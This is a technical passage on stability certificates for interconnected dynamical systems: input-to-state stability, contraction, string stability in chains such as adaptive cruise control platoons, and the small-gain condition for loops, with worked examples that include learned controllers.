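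The function b grows with the initial distance and decays to zero over time, while g is zero at zero and grows with the largest size of the input. The disturbance bound derived above is the special case in which b is βα^t|x_0| and g multiplies the input by a constant. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* presents ISS as the nonlinear counterpart of a finite gain. Because g can be nonlinear, even the slow system x⁺ = x/√(x² + 1) + w is ISS, with a g that rises steeply from zero.

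An ISS Lyapunov function must decrease except for an allowance that depends on the input, as in the inequality V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) + ψ|w|. Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, reviews the theorem that a continuous-time system is ISS exactly when such a function exists. Finding one is usually the only practical way to prove ISS for a nonlinear system, according to *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* (2019). That survey listed the existence of such functions for general infinite-dimensional systems as an open problem. Bachmann and Mironchenko (2026), in *Converse Lyapunov theorem for input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems*, have since proved it for a broad class under an additional regularity condition. The class includes systems with delays, whose state in continuous time includes a stretch of the recent past.

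Some texts use a looser condition that requires V to fall only when the state is large compared with the input. *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems* (Grüne and Kellett, 2014) shows that the two conditions are not equivalent when the next state can jump as the current state varies. Suppose x⁺ = 0.5x whenever |x| ≥ |u|, and x⁺ = 1 otherwise. V = |x| halves whenever the state is at least as large as the input, so the looser condition holds. But a constant input of 0.001, or even 0.000001, eventually sends the state to 1. Controllers that switch between modes can produce such jumps, so their certificates should bound V(x⁺) for every pair of state and input.

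Exponential stability without inputs does not imply ISS. Take

x⁺ = 0.5x + xu.

Consider the system x⁺ = (0.5 + u)x. With u = 0, the state halves at each step from every start. With a constant u = 0.5 it stays where it started, and with a constant u = 1 it becomes x⁺ = 1.5x and grows without limit from any nonzero start. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, notes that stability without inputs guarantees a bounded response in linear systems but not in general. The guarantee fails here because the input multiplies the state. Physical plants often contain such products. A drone's sideways acceleration, for instance, depends on its thrust multiplied by the sine of its tilt.

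Two extra conditions rule out this failure. The input must have a limited effect at every state, so that |f(x, u) − f(x, 0)| ≤ L|u| with the same L everywhere. V must also have a finite Lipschitz constant ℓ. Then

V(f(x, u)) ≤ V(f(x, 0)) + ℓL|u| ≤ ρV(x) + ℓL|u|,

which is the disturbance inequality with ψ = ℓL. In the counterexample, the effect of the input is |x||u|, so no fixed L works. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, give a related pair of conditions in continuous time. The pull towards rest must have at least strength c whatever the input, and the effect of the input must have a Lipschitz constant ℓ. The gain is then at most ℓ/c.

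If f has a Lipschitz constant in the state as well, an exponentially stable system has a suitable V. One choice is the largest value of |x_t|/a^t over enough future steps, with a slightly above α. Neural networks with common activation functions such as tanh or ReLU have such a Lipschitz constant, so ISS follows for many learned loops whose inputs enter by addition. The resulting gain may be very large, though. For β = 5, α = 0.9, a = 0.95 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, V has to cover 30 steps, and ℓ could be as large as (1.5/0.95)^29, which is more than half a million. A proof that a loop is ISS is of little use for composing modules without a reasonably small gain.

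A known limit on the input can rescue a system that is not ISS. If |u| never exceeds 0.4, the counterexample shrinks by at least 10% a step. A limit on the input's total over time also helps. For this system,

|x_t| ≤ 0.5^t · e^(2S) · |x_0|,

where S is the sum of all |u| up to then. Ten steps at u = 1 multiply the state by 58, after which it decays again. Control theorists call this kind of property integral ISS, and *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* recommends it for practical systems that cannot meet the stricter definition.

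The same theory applies to the training of a controller, since gradient descent is itself a system with a state, and errors in the estimated gradient are its disturbances. Sontag proves that descent in continuous time is ISS if the cost and the size of its gradient both grow without limit towards the edge of the allowed set. One example is the plant ẋ = x + u with the controller u = −kx, which is stabilising only for k > 1. The cost is J(k) = (k² + 1)/(2(k − 1)), with slope

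J′(k) = 1/2 − 1/(k − 1)².

The slope of the cost grows without bound as k approaches 1, so no bounded gradient error can push the controller out of the stabilising set. Sontag states that costs of this type meet the theorem's conditions in general, but here the slope never exceeds 1/2 as k grows. A persistent gradient error larger than 1/2 would therefore make k increase forever. The controller would still stabilise the plant, but at an ever higher cost, so in this example the guarantee holds only for small enough errors.

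### Guarantees between trajectories

Every bound so far limits the distance from one known resting state. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *React to Surprises* that this is not enough for learned controllers, because designers want these controllers to perform well over a wide range of operating conditions, some of which may not appear in the training data. A designer who certifies a module in isolation also may not know where it will rest once connected. A guarantee about the distance between any two trajectories avoids both problems.

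Barbara and colleagues call a system contracting if any two trajectories x and x′ with the same input satisfy

|x_t − x′_t| ≤ βα^t|x_0 − x′_0|,

with α below 1. For differentiable systems, Tran and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the usual definition of contraction, which concerns the growth of infinitesimally small gaps.

Contraction is stronger than exponential stability. Tran and colleagues describe a system in the plane whose state halves its distance to a moving reference point at every step and turns around that point by an angle equal to its old distance. Every trajectory approaches the reference exponentially, with β = 1 and α = 0.5. But two states on the same ray from the reference, at distances of 100 and 100 + π, land on opposite sides of it after one step, and the gap between them grows from about 3 to about 102. The gap grows even more for such pairs further out,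 so no single β can satisfy the definition of contraction for all starting states. Within a closed, bounded region that trajectories never leave, the two properties are equivalent under a mild smoothness condition.

Incremental ISS adds a difference between inputs. D'Amico and colleagues define it as a bound on the gap between two trajectories, made up of a fading term from the gap between their starts and a term that depends on the largest gap between their inputs. They note that it implies ordinary ISS. An explicit gain follows if the update satisfies

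|f(x, u) − f(x′, u′)| ≤ α|x − x′| + L|u − u′|.

Let d_t be the gap between the states and D the largest gap between the inputs. Then d_{t+1} ≤ αd_t + LD, which is the same recursion as for V under a disturbance, and so

d_t ≤ α^t d_0 + LD/(1 − α).

The gain is L/(1 − α). In continuous time, Davydov and colleagues obtain ℓ/c. If the system overshoots, as the chain does, the one-step inequality fails for plain distance but may hold for a weighted distance such as √(x² + 42y²).

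A plant with a small learned correction might obey

x⁺ = 0.3x + 0.5tanh(x) + u.

Its slope lies between 0.3 and 0.8 everywhere, so α = 0.8, L = 1 and the gain is 5. With u = 0 the state rests at zero, and a constant extra push of 0.1 moves it to 0.44. With u = 10 the state rests at 15, and the same extra push moves it by only 0.14. Both shifts are within the incremental bound of 0.5. An ordinary ISS bound centred on zero with the same gain would place the state within 50 of zero for u = 10 and within 50.5 for u = 10.1. These bounds are correct but give no information about the effect of the extra push.

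The resting state may also keep moving. If u changes by at most δ at each step, the resting state moves by at most Lδ/(1 − α), and the state follows it with an error that ends up no larger than

Lδ/(1 − α)².

In the example, a drift of 0.01 per step leads to an error of at most 0.25. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues prove the continuous-time version of this bound in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*. Their bound is proportional to the speed of the change and inversely proportional to the square of the contraction rate, so doubling the rate cuts the bound to a quarter.

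Contraction also makes it easier to estimate the internal state that a recurrent neural network carries from one step to the next. This state may be wrong at startup. D'Amico and colleagues point out that if the network satisfies the incremental bound, it can be estimated by running a copy of the network on the same inputs, because the network and its copy converge wherever they start. With α = 0.8, an initial gap of 1 between their states falls below 0.01 in 21 steps.

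Contraction alone does not keep the state bounded. Tran and colleagues give the example

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t − 0.5t − 1.

The gap between any two trajectories halves at every step, but the trajectory that starts at 0 goes to −1, −2, −3 and so on, so all trajectories are unbounded. Proving boundedness requires one more fact, such as that one trajectory stays bounded, or that there is a limit on how far a single step can move the state from x = 0.

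The main limitation of contraction is that a contracting system can have only one resting state under a constant input. Two resting states would stay the same distance apart forever, but contraction requires that distance to shrink. Contraction therefore rules out any module that has to store a decision. For example, the single-neuron network x⁺ = tanh(2x) stores one bit by settling near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign of its starting state. Contraction also rules out a walking robot that generates its own rhythm, because two copies that start half a stride apart stay out of step. A designer can certify contraction around each resting state separately, but those certificates do not cover the switch from one to another.

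Proofs of contraction can also fail for systems with a single resting state. Kozachkov and colleagues describe a continuous-time network of two neurons in which the first strongly excites the second and the second strongly inhibits the first. Under constant input, the network settles into the same resting state from every starting point. Yet they prove that it does not contract in any fixed quadratic distance, the kind of distance that the simplest certificates use.

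### Why Jacobian eigenvalues are not enough

The Jacobian of a system is the matrix of slopes that describes how a small change in the state affects the next state, or in continuous time the rate of change. Some machine-learning papers have inferred stability from its eigenvalues. Kozachkov and colleagues cite two, from 2017 and 2019, that treat a nonlinear system as stable if the eigenvalues of its Jacobian have negative real parts everywhere. They point out that the claim is generally false. In continuous time, a standard counterexample is ẋ = A(t)x with

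A(t) = [−1 + 1.5cos²t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t; −1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5sin²t],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The real part of both eigenvalues is −0.25 at every moment, but the trajectory e^(t/2)(cos t, −sin t) grows without limit.

In discrete time the corresponding condition is that the eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, and it fails even when the equations do not change over time. Consider

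x⁺ = −1.1y³/(1 + x² + y²),  y⁺ = 1.1x³/(1 + x² + y²).

Both eigenvalues stay below 0.96 in absolute value at every state. The system returns to rest if it starts at (1, 0), but if it starts at (4, 0), it moves to (0, 4.14), then to (−4.30, 0), and keeps circling outward at a growth rate that approaches 10% a step.

Eigenvalues describe what happens when the same matrix is applied repeatedly, but in a nonlinear system the matrix changes as the state moves. At (4, 0) both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are zero, but it still turns a small change in x into a change in y 1.16 times as large. At the next step the state is on the other axis, where the Jacobian turns that change in y into a larger change in x.

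A correct test measures this stretching with the same yardstick at every state. Tran and colleagues prove that a differentiable system contracts if a single positive definite matrix P, which defines a weighted distance, satisfies

JᵀPJ ≤ ρP

for the Jacobian J at every state, with one ρ below 1. The inequality means that a single step multiplies small gaps by at most √ρ in that distance, so the bound still holds after many steps with different Jacobians. Eigenvalues do answer a narrower question. If they have absolute value below 1 at the resting state itself, the system is exponentially stable for small enough deviations, but they give no information about how large the region of attraction is.

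## Modules in series: what a chain preserves and what it amplifies

In a series connection, each module affects only the modules after it, so no signal can travel back around and reinforce itself. This makes certificates easy to combine. Two exponentially stable modules form an exponentially stable chain however strong the connection is, as long as the second module responds to its input with a finite gain. But a stable chain can amplify a disturbance, and in a long chain this amplification can matter more than the stability.

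### Two modules

Let V₁ and V₂ be norm-like Lyapunov functions for the two modules, and suppose that

V₁⁺ ≤ ρV₁  and  V₂⁺ ≤ ρV₂ + γV₁.

The second inequality is the disturbance inequality from the previous section, with the state of the upstream module as the disturbance. A certificate for the chain is the weighted sum W = V₁ + εV₂ with a small positive ε, because

W⁺ ≤ ρV₁ + ε(ρV₂ + γV₁) = (ρ + εγ)V₁ + ρεV₂ ≤ (ρ + εγ)W.

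The rate ρ + εγ is below 1 whenever ε is below (1 − ρ)/γ. For any finite γ, we can choose a positive ε that small, so the chain is exponentially stable.

A smaller ε brings the proven rate closer to ρ but raises the overshoot constant, because the certificate bounds V₂ only by W/ε. If ρ = 0.9, γ = 1, and the chain starts at V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 0, then the worst-case V₂ at step t is t·0.9^(t−1), which rises to about 3.87 at steps 9 and 10 before it decays.

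| Step | Largest possible V₂ | Bound with ε = 0.05 | Bound with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.87 | 12.0 | 38.9 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.54 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.008 |

All these bounds are valid, so a designer can use the smallest one at each step. With the best ε for each step, the bound on V₂ from this starting point is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the true worst case.

The factor t appears only because both modules decay at the same rate. If the rates ρ₁ and ρ₂ differ, the worst case from the same start is γ(ρ₁^t − ρ₂^t)/(ρ₁ − ρ₂), and the chain decays at the rate of its slower module.

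Suppose a disturbance adds up to 0.1 to V₁ at each step. As in the previous section, V₁ is eventually no larger than 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Using 1 as the bound on the second module's input, the same calculation gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The link has a gain of γ/(1 − ρ) = 10, which the theorem does not bound, so a chain can be exponentially stable and still amplify a small disturbance to an unacceptable level.

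### Why the second module must be input-to-state stable

The proof uses one finite γ for all states. As the previous section showed, exponential stability without inputs does not supply one. In continuous time, the failure can be even more abrupt. Consider

ẋ = −x + x²y,  ẏ = −y.

Each module is exponentially stable alone, since x obeys ẋ = −x when y is zero. But the product z = xy obeys

ż = −2z + z²,

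which grows whenever z exceeds 2. If x₀y₀ > 2, the state becomes infinite at time ½ln(z₀/(z₀ − 2)). From x = 4 and y = 1 this takes 0.35 time units, during which y falls only to 0.71. A smaller y does not remove the danger, because x₀ = 400 and y₀ = 0.01 give the same product and the same escape time.

A discrete-time system cannot become infinite in finitely many steps, but it can diverge in the same way. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x + x²y and y⁺ = 0.5y, with x = 4 and y = 0.5 at the start, x goes to 10, 30, 127.5 and about 1,080 while y halves at every step.

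In both examples the effect of y grows with the square of x, so the second module is not ISS. Even a small constant y makes x diverge from a large enough start. *Reduction of the small gain condition for large-scale interconnections* (2012) analyses each module by treating the states of the other modules as independent inputs, so the second module needs to be ISS. A local certificate can also be enough if the designer shows that the transient stays within |x| ≤ r. In that region the term x²y is at most r²|y|, so γ = r² works.

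One might hope to avoid the escape by making the first module decay faster. This helps when that module has a single state. With ẏ = −λy, escape requires x₀y₀ > 1 + λ, so a larger λ makes it less likely. But suppose the first module has a position p and a velocity v, and a controller brings p to rest at rate λ:

ṗ = v,  v̇ = −λ²p − 2λv,  ẋ = −x − x²v.

From p = 1 and v = 0, the velocity peaks at λ/e, about 0.37λ, which grows with λ because a faster return needs a higher speed. The second module now escapes if x₀ > (1 + 1/λ)². This threshold is 4 for λ = 1, 1.21 for λ = 10 and 1.02 for λ = 100, so faster decay makes the chain less safe. Héctor Sussmann and Petar Kokotović analysed this effect in 1991 and called it the peaking phenomenon. It is the overshoot from the pole-placement result in the first section, which here can make the nonlinear downstream module escape. If the downstream module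 has a finite gain, peaking produces a large transient but no escape.

### A learned predictor that feeds a controller

Suppose a recurrent neural network forecasts an outside force d on the toy plant, which becomes x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d. The controller u = −0.7x − d̂ cancels the forecast force d̂, which leaves

x⁺ = 0.5x + (d − d̂).

The forecast error drives a stable loop, so γ = 1. If the network starts with a wrong internal state that causes an initial error of 1, and this error shrinks by a fifth at each step, x rises to 1.3 at step 2 and then decays. A lasting forecast error of up to 0.1 adds at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the plant starts at rest, it therefore stays within 1.5 of rest.

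If the controller is itself a network, γ depends on its Lipschitz constant with respect to the forecast. If the controller reacts 20 times as strongly to forecast errors, the chain is still exponentially stable, but the same errors could move the plant by up to 30.

Accuracy on recorded data is more informative here than it was for the controllers in the second section. The controller cannot change the predictor's inputs, so the error measured on recorded data carries over to operation as long as outside conditions stay similar. This holds only if the modules are truly in series. If the predictor uses a sensor that responds to the plant's motion, the modules form a loop, which a later section covers.

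A version of the series result also holds for contraction, and Kozachkov and colleagues use it to connect recurrent networks. The series links may be nonlinear, but their construction requires feedback links to be linear. They also apply the result within a single network. If the neurons can be ordered so that each receives signals only from itself and earlier neurons, the network is a chain of single neurons, and it contracts if each neuron contracts alone.

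### Long chains and string stability

In a chain of identical modules, each link multiplies the bound on a lasting disturbance by the same gain, g = γ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.11, the chain is exponentially stable at any length, but g is 1.1, so 20 links multiply the bound by about 6.7.

A brief disturbance can behave differently because it spreads out in time as it travels. Suppose each module in this chain follows x_i⁺ = 0.9x_i + 0.11x_{i−1}, and only the first starts away from rest, at distance 1. The peak deviation is only 0.63 after 20 links but about 3 after 40. A test on a short chain with a brief disturbance could therefore miss the amplification.

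String stability rules out such growth with length. Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability*, require that the bounds on how each module responds to inputs at the ends of the chain be the same for every length. They include the long-known result that a one-way chain is string stable if the gain per link is at most 1. Their linear example in continuous time is

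ẋ_i = ax_{i−1} − kx_i.

If k > 0, a chain of any fixed length is exponentially stable for every a, but the condition for string stability is |a| ≤ k. In the definition used by Karafyllis and colleagues, the part of the bound that comes from the starting states can depend on the chain's length. In their one-way result, this part is a sum over all the modules, so it can grow as the chain gets longer.

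Scalable ISS is stricter. It also allows a disturbance at every module instead of only at the ends. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, adapt an earlier definition to discrete time. A network is scalably ISS if

max_i |x_i(t)| ≤ b(max_i |x_i(0)|, t) + g(max_i |w_i|),

where |w_i| is the largest disturbance that module i ever receives. The functions b and g are as in ordinary ISS, but neither may depend on the number of modules. The bound therefore remains valid when modules join or leave, provided that the modules still satisfy the same conditions. *Scalable robustness of interconnected systems subject to structural changes* (2020) studies such changes.

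Zhou, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Each module needs a Lyapunov function with

V_i⁺ ≤ Σ_j γ_ij V_j + ψ|w_i|,

where the sum includes the module itself, its coefficients add up to at most 1 − ε, and the bounds that tie V_i to distance are the same for all modules. The proof follows the largest V_i in the network, which we can call M. Every V_j is at most M, so M⁺ ≤ (1 − ε)M + ψw_max. This is the recursion for a single module, and its ultimate bound is ψw_max/ε for any number of modules.

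In a chain the coefficients are ρ and γ, so the condition is ρ + γ < 1, or equivalently a link gain γ/(1 − ρ) below 1. This condition limits γ, which ordinary stability does not, because the bound must be independent of the chain's length. With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the ultimate bound is 20ψw_max for a chain of any length. With γ = 0.11, the coefficients add up to 1.01 and no bound holds for every length.

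### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Cars that follow one another in a lane form a chain, because each driver reacts mainly to the car ahead. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) automates this reaction by measuring the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, then accelerating or braking to keep a set time gap. Road tests of ACC show what happens when engineers tune a module mainly for its own performance and then connect many copies. They are not evidence about neural networks, because commercial ACC mostly follows fixed rules.

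Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, six with combustion engines and one hybrid. A lead car drove set speed patterns while the test car followed under ACC, for more than 1,200 miles in total. The manufacturers do not publish their control rules, so the researchers fitted a simple model to each car:

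v̇ = k₁(s − η − hv) + k₂(v_lead − v).

Here s is the distance to the car ahead, η the distance at standstill, v the speed and h the time gap. The model also includes a sensor delay of up to a second. All seven fitted models were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

A car can be stable alone and still fail this test. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give conditions for linear models without delay. For the model above, a single car settles behind a steady leader whenever k₁, k₂ and h are positive, but string stability also requires

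k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

For one of the sedans at its shortest setting, Gunter and colleagues found k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and h = 0.82 seconds. These values make the left side 0.59, and with the same k₁ and k₂ the gap would have to be about 2.5 seconds to satisfy the condition. With the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds, the model amplifies a speed oscillation with a period of about 35 seconds by a factor of 1.28 per car. A follower has to match any lasting change in its leader's speed, so the lowest that tuning can bring the largest gain is exactly 1, which is the borderline case of the theorem above.

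The researchers then put seven of these sedans, all at the shortest setting, behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 mph, the minimum for its ACC, and the system handed control back to the driver. The 6 mph drop had grown to more than 25 mph, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so in this case it understated the instability. For the other six car models, the conclusion is based only on the fitted equations.

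A string-unstable platoon can still damp some disturbances. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) fitted string-unstable models to a 2015 luxury electric car and found this damping in simulated platoons of moderate size.

In tests of mixed platoons, disturbances grew or shrank along the line depending on the cars' gap setting. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, ran ten different cars from seven makes in a line at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. A robot-driven car led them at 30 or 40 km/h and braked at set moments. At the shortest gap settings, the typical disturbance more than doubled between the first follower and the last. At medium settings it stayed about the same, and at the longest it roughly halved. These results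 come directly from measured speeds, without a fitted model.

The last result seems to contradict Gunter and colleagues, who found instability at the longest settings too. Different gaps may partly explain the discrepancy. At 30 km/h the longest settings in Hungary could exceed four seconds, whereas the longest fitted gaps in the American tests were about two seconds. The tests also measured different things, since a platoon can damp the braking events in a test and still amplify slower oscillations.

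On a second track in Hungary, the leader held a constant speed, and a change of slope was enough to start a disturbance. In one run at the shortest settings, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that regulators require string stability. The rules for ACC did not cover it because they treated ACC as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision.

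Researchers later tested whether electric cars, whose motors respond faster, amplify speed changes less. Lapardhaja, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential Congestion Relief from Electric Vehicles*, used pairs of cars on rural roads in California. When the leader slowed from 55 to 25 mph, a Hyundai IONIQ 5 at its short gap setting did not amplify the change and a Polestar 2 amplified it slightly. A Tesla Model 3 was string-unstable, much like the combustion cars in earlier tests. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared 326 recorded leader–follower pairs and found smoother speeds in electric cars, but they did not measure growth along a chain. An electric motor is not sufficient for string stability, because five of the ten cars in the Hungarian platoon were fully electric.

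In November 2023, Donà, Mattas and colleagues found a more basic fault in one of three recent cars with advanced driver assistance, which they drove for about 3,000 km in Germany (*Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, 2024). Behind a leader at constant speed, the car's own speed kept swinging by about 0.9 m/s either way, with a period of 27 seconds. The series theorem does not apply to this car, because the module is not exponentially stable even alone. The swing raised the car's estimated fuel use by only about 1%, but when the researchers gave the leader of a simulated platoon the same swing, typical accelerations rose by 50% with five cars and by 111% with twenty.

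It is less clear whether human drivers do better. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed the Hungarian data and a five-car test in Sweden by estimating a gain for each pair of cars. It found the ACC platoons string unstable, while 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were below 1. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report that a line of 25 human drivers in Hefei, China, damped small disturbances, whereas a simulated ACC line with parameters from Gunter and colleagues developed six stop-and-go waves. They suggest that people help by leaving disproportionately large gaps at higher speeds. But they compared real drivers with simulated ACC cars, and other experiments suggest the opposite. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a well-known Japanese test from 2008 in which 22 human drivers on a circular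 track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

Radio links between cars can remove much of the amplification by letting a follower react to a change in speed before its own sensors detect it. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2014 test in which four cars that were string unstable with ordinary ACC became string stable with radio links. They also describe a 2023 motorway trial with 100 specially equipped cars, in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning reduced stop-and-go waves.

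*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a neural network that predicts how vehicle platoons move, includes disturbance amplification in its training objective so that its forecasts do not damp a wave that a real platoon would amplify. A training penalty encourages this behaviour but does not prove it, so Zhou, Wu and colleagues train neural certificates for platoons and check them with a verifier.

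## Modules in a loop: the small-gain condition

A chain of modules stays exponentially stable however strong its links are, but a loop may not, because each module's output eventually returns to it as an input. The small-gain condition tests whether the signal shrinks on every trip around the loop, so that the returning signals add up to a finite total. An engineer can apply it without knowing what is inside the modules, because it needs only one number for each connection and one for each module's own decay.

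### The gain around a single loop

Zames (1966) proved in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* that the signals in a loop stay bounded if the product of the gains around it is less than 1. The theorem also holds for nonlinear modules and modules that change over time, where the eigenvalue test fails.

The argument takes a few lines. Let e₁ and e₂ be the total signals that enter the two modules, g₁ and g₂ the modules' gains, and w₁ and w₂ the disturbances. Each module receives its own disturbance plus the other module's output, so

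|e₁| ≤ |w₁| + g₂|e₂|  and  |e₂| ≤ |w₂| + g₁|e₁|,

where the bars stand for the largest value up to some time T. Putting the second inequality into the first gives |e₁| ≤ |w₁| + g₂|w₂| + g₁g₂|e₁|. If g₁g₂ is below 1, it follows that

|e₁| ≤ (|w₁| + g₂|w₂|)/(1 − g₁g₂).

This bound does not depend on T, so it holds forever.

In the two-module example from the first section, x⁺ = 0.5x + ay and y⁺ = 0.5y + bx, an input y of size 1 can move x at most |a|/(1 − 0.5) = 2|a| from rest. The gains are therefore 2|a| and 2|b|, and the condition is 4|ab| < 1, or |ab| < 0.25.

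The same algebra bounds the closed loop's gain from w₁ to the first module's output by g₁/(1 − g₁g₂), so the loop can serve as a single module in a larger loop. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) applies this approach to a hierarchy of linear modules, checking each loop from the bottom up. It also gives a phase condition, which can establish stability when the gains are too large for the small-gain condition.

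Zames's theorem bounds the signals but gives no decay rate and no information about internal states that do not show up in a module's output. Lyapunov functions provide the decay rate and the information about those states.

### Combining the certificates

Suppose that each of N modules has a norm-like Lyapunov function V_i, and that

V_i⁺ ≤ γ_i1V_1 + … + γ_iNV_N + ψ|w|.

The coefficients form the gain matrix Γ. The diagonal entry γ_ii is module i's own decay rate, and the off-diagonal entry γ_ij bounds the effect of module j on module i in one step.

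To build one function for the whole, choose a positive weight ξ_i for each module and let

V = max_i V_i/ξ_i.

By this definition no V_j is larger than ξ_jV. Substituting that into the inequality for module i and dividing by ξ_i gives

V_i⁺/ξ_i ≤ ((Γξ)_i/ξ_i)·V + (ψ/ξ_i)|w|,

where (Γξ)_i stands for the sum γ_i1ξ_1 + … + γ_iNξ_N. Let ρ be the largest of the ratios (Γξ)_i/ξ_i, and ξ_min the smallest weight. Then

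V⁺ ≤ ρV + (ψ/ξ_min)|w|.

This is the disturbance inequality for a single module, so if ρ is below 1, V is a certificate for the whole network, with decay rate ρ and ultimate bound ψw_max/(ξ_min(1 − ρ)). If every module satisfies c₁|x_i| ≤ V_i ≤ c₂|x_i| and we measure the whole state by its largest |x_i|, the overshoot constant is c₂/c₁ times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) uses the same construction in continuous time.

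Consider the gain matrix

Γ = [0.5, 0.8; 0.2, 0.5].

With equal weights, the ratios are the row sums, 1.3 and 0.7. The first is above 1, so equal weights do not establish that the loop is stable. The weights ξ = (2, 1) give Γξ = (1.8, 0.9). Both ratios are then 0.9, which is below 1, so the loop is exponentially stable.

Choosing the weights amounts to choosing units for each V_i. If we halve V₁, the second module's effect on the first falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the first module's effect on the second rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Both rows now sum to 0.9. The row-sum test that Zhou and colleagues use for scalable ISS is the case of equal weights, so its result depends on how the designer scaled each V_i. But the designer can check each module's row without knowing the rest of the network.

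In this example, any weight ratio ξ₁/ξ₂ between 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 gives a rate below 1. For two modules in general, the ratio must lie between γ₁₂/(1 − γ₁₁) and (1 − γ₂₂)/γ₂₁. Such a ratio exists exactly when

[γ₁₂/(1 − γ₁₁)] · [γ₂₁/(1 − γ₂₂)] < 1.

The two factors are the gains of the two links, here 1.6 and 0.4, so this is Zames's condition again.

### When suitable weights exist

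For larger networks, trying out ratios is impractical. Weights that give a rate below 1 exist exactly when the spectral radius of Γ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1.

Such weights imply a small spectral radius. Suppose Γξ ≤ ρξ in every component. Since Γ has no negative entries, applying it t times gives Γ^tξ ≤ ρ^tξ. The powers of Γ therefore shrink to zero at least as fast as ρ^t, so the spectral radius is at most ρ. Thus no choice of weights can prove a rate below the spectral radius.

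In the other direction, if the spectral radius is below 1, the sum I + Γ + Γ² + … converges to (I − Γ)⁻¹. Let **1** be the vector of ones and take

ξ = (I − Γ)⁻¹**1**.

Every weight is at least 1, because the sum starts with I and its other terms are nonnegative. Since Γξ = ξ − **1**, each ratio is 1 − 1/ξ_i, which is below 1. An engineer can therefore test a network by solving the linear equations (I − Γ)ξ = **1** and checking that every ξ_i is positive.

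These weights also give sharp disturbance bounds. If every V_i is at most ξ_iψw_max, the same bound holds after one step, because V_i is then at most (ξ_i − 1)ψw_max + ψw_max. From a larger start, the excess over these bounds shrinks at least as fast as 1 − 1/ξ_max per step. In the example, ξ = (14.4, 7.8). If ψw_max = 0.1, V₁ ends up no larger than 1.44 and V₂ no larger than 0.78, whereas each module alone would stay within 0.2. With the weights (2, 1), the bounds are looser, at 2 and 1, but the guaranteed decay is faster, with a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.93.

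If every module affects every other, directly or through intermediate modules, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem Γ has an eigenvector with only positive entries. Using this eigenvector as ξ gives the fastest provable rate, which equals the spectral radius of Γ. The weights (2, 1) are such an eigenvector.

Dashkovskiy and colleagues list several equivalent forms of the condition. In one, the spectral radius of Γ is below 1 exactly when no nonzero, nonnegative list of sizes s satisfies Γs ≥ s in every component. This means that for any nonzero pattern of deviations, at least one module must end the step with a smaller V than it had.

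### Stable loops that fail the test

In the two-module example, V₁ = |x| and V₂ = |y| give the gain matrix [0.5, |a|; |b|, 0.5], whose spectral radius is 0.5 + √|ab|.

| a | b | True growth factor per step | Spectral radius of Γ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | passes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | fails, and is unstable |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1.1 | fails, and is unstable |
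| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.78 | 1.1 | fails, although stable |

The test is exact when the connections reinforce each other. It rejects the stable loop in the last row because Γ contains only the sizes of the connections, not their signs, and sizes alone do not distinguish this loop from the growing one, as noted in the first section. The loop is stable for ab between −0.75 and 0.25, but the test accepts only values between −0.25 and 0.25, half of that range.

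In this or any other network, the small-gain condition is necessary to guarantee stability for every set of modules that fits the bounds. If the spectral radius is 1 or more, modules that follow V_i⁺ = γ_i1V_1 + … + γ_iNV_N meet every bound but fail to return to rest. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009), in *Small gain theorems for large scale systems*, cite a similar result on robust stability for a suitably modified notion of gain. To certify more loops, the designer needs more information about the modules, such as the sign of each connection, which the next section uses.

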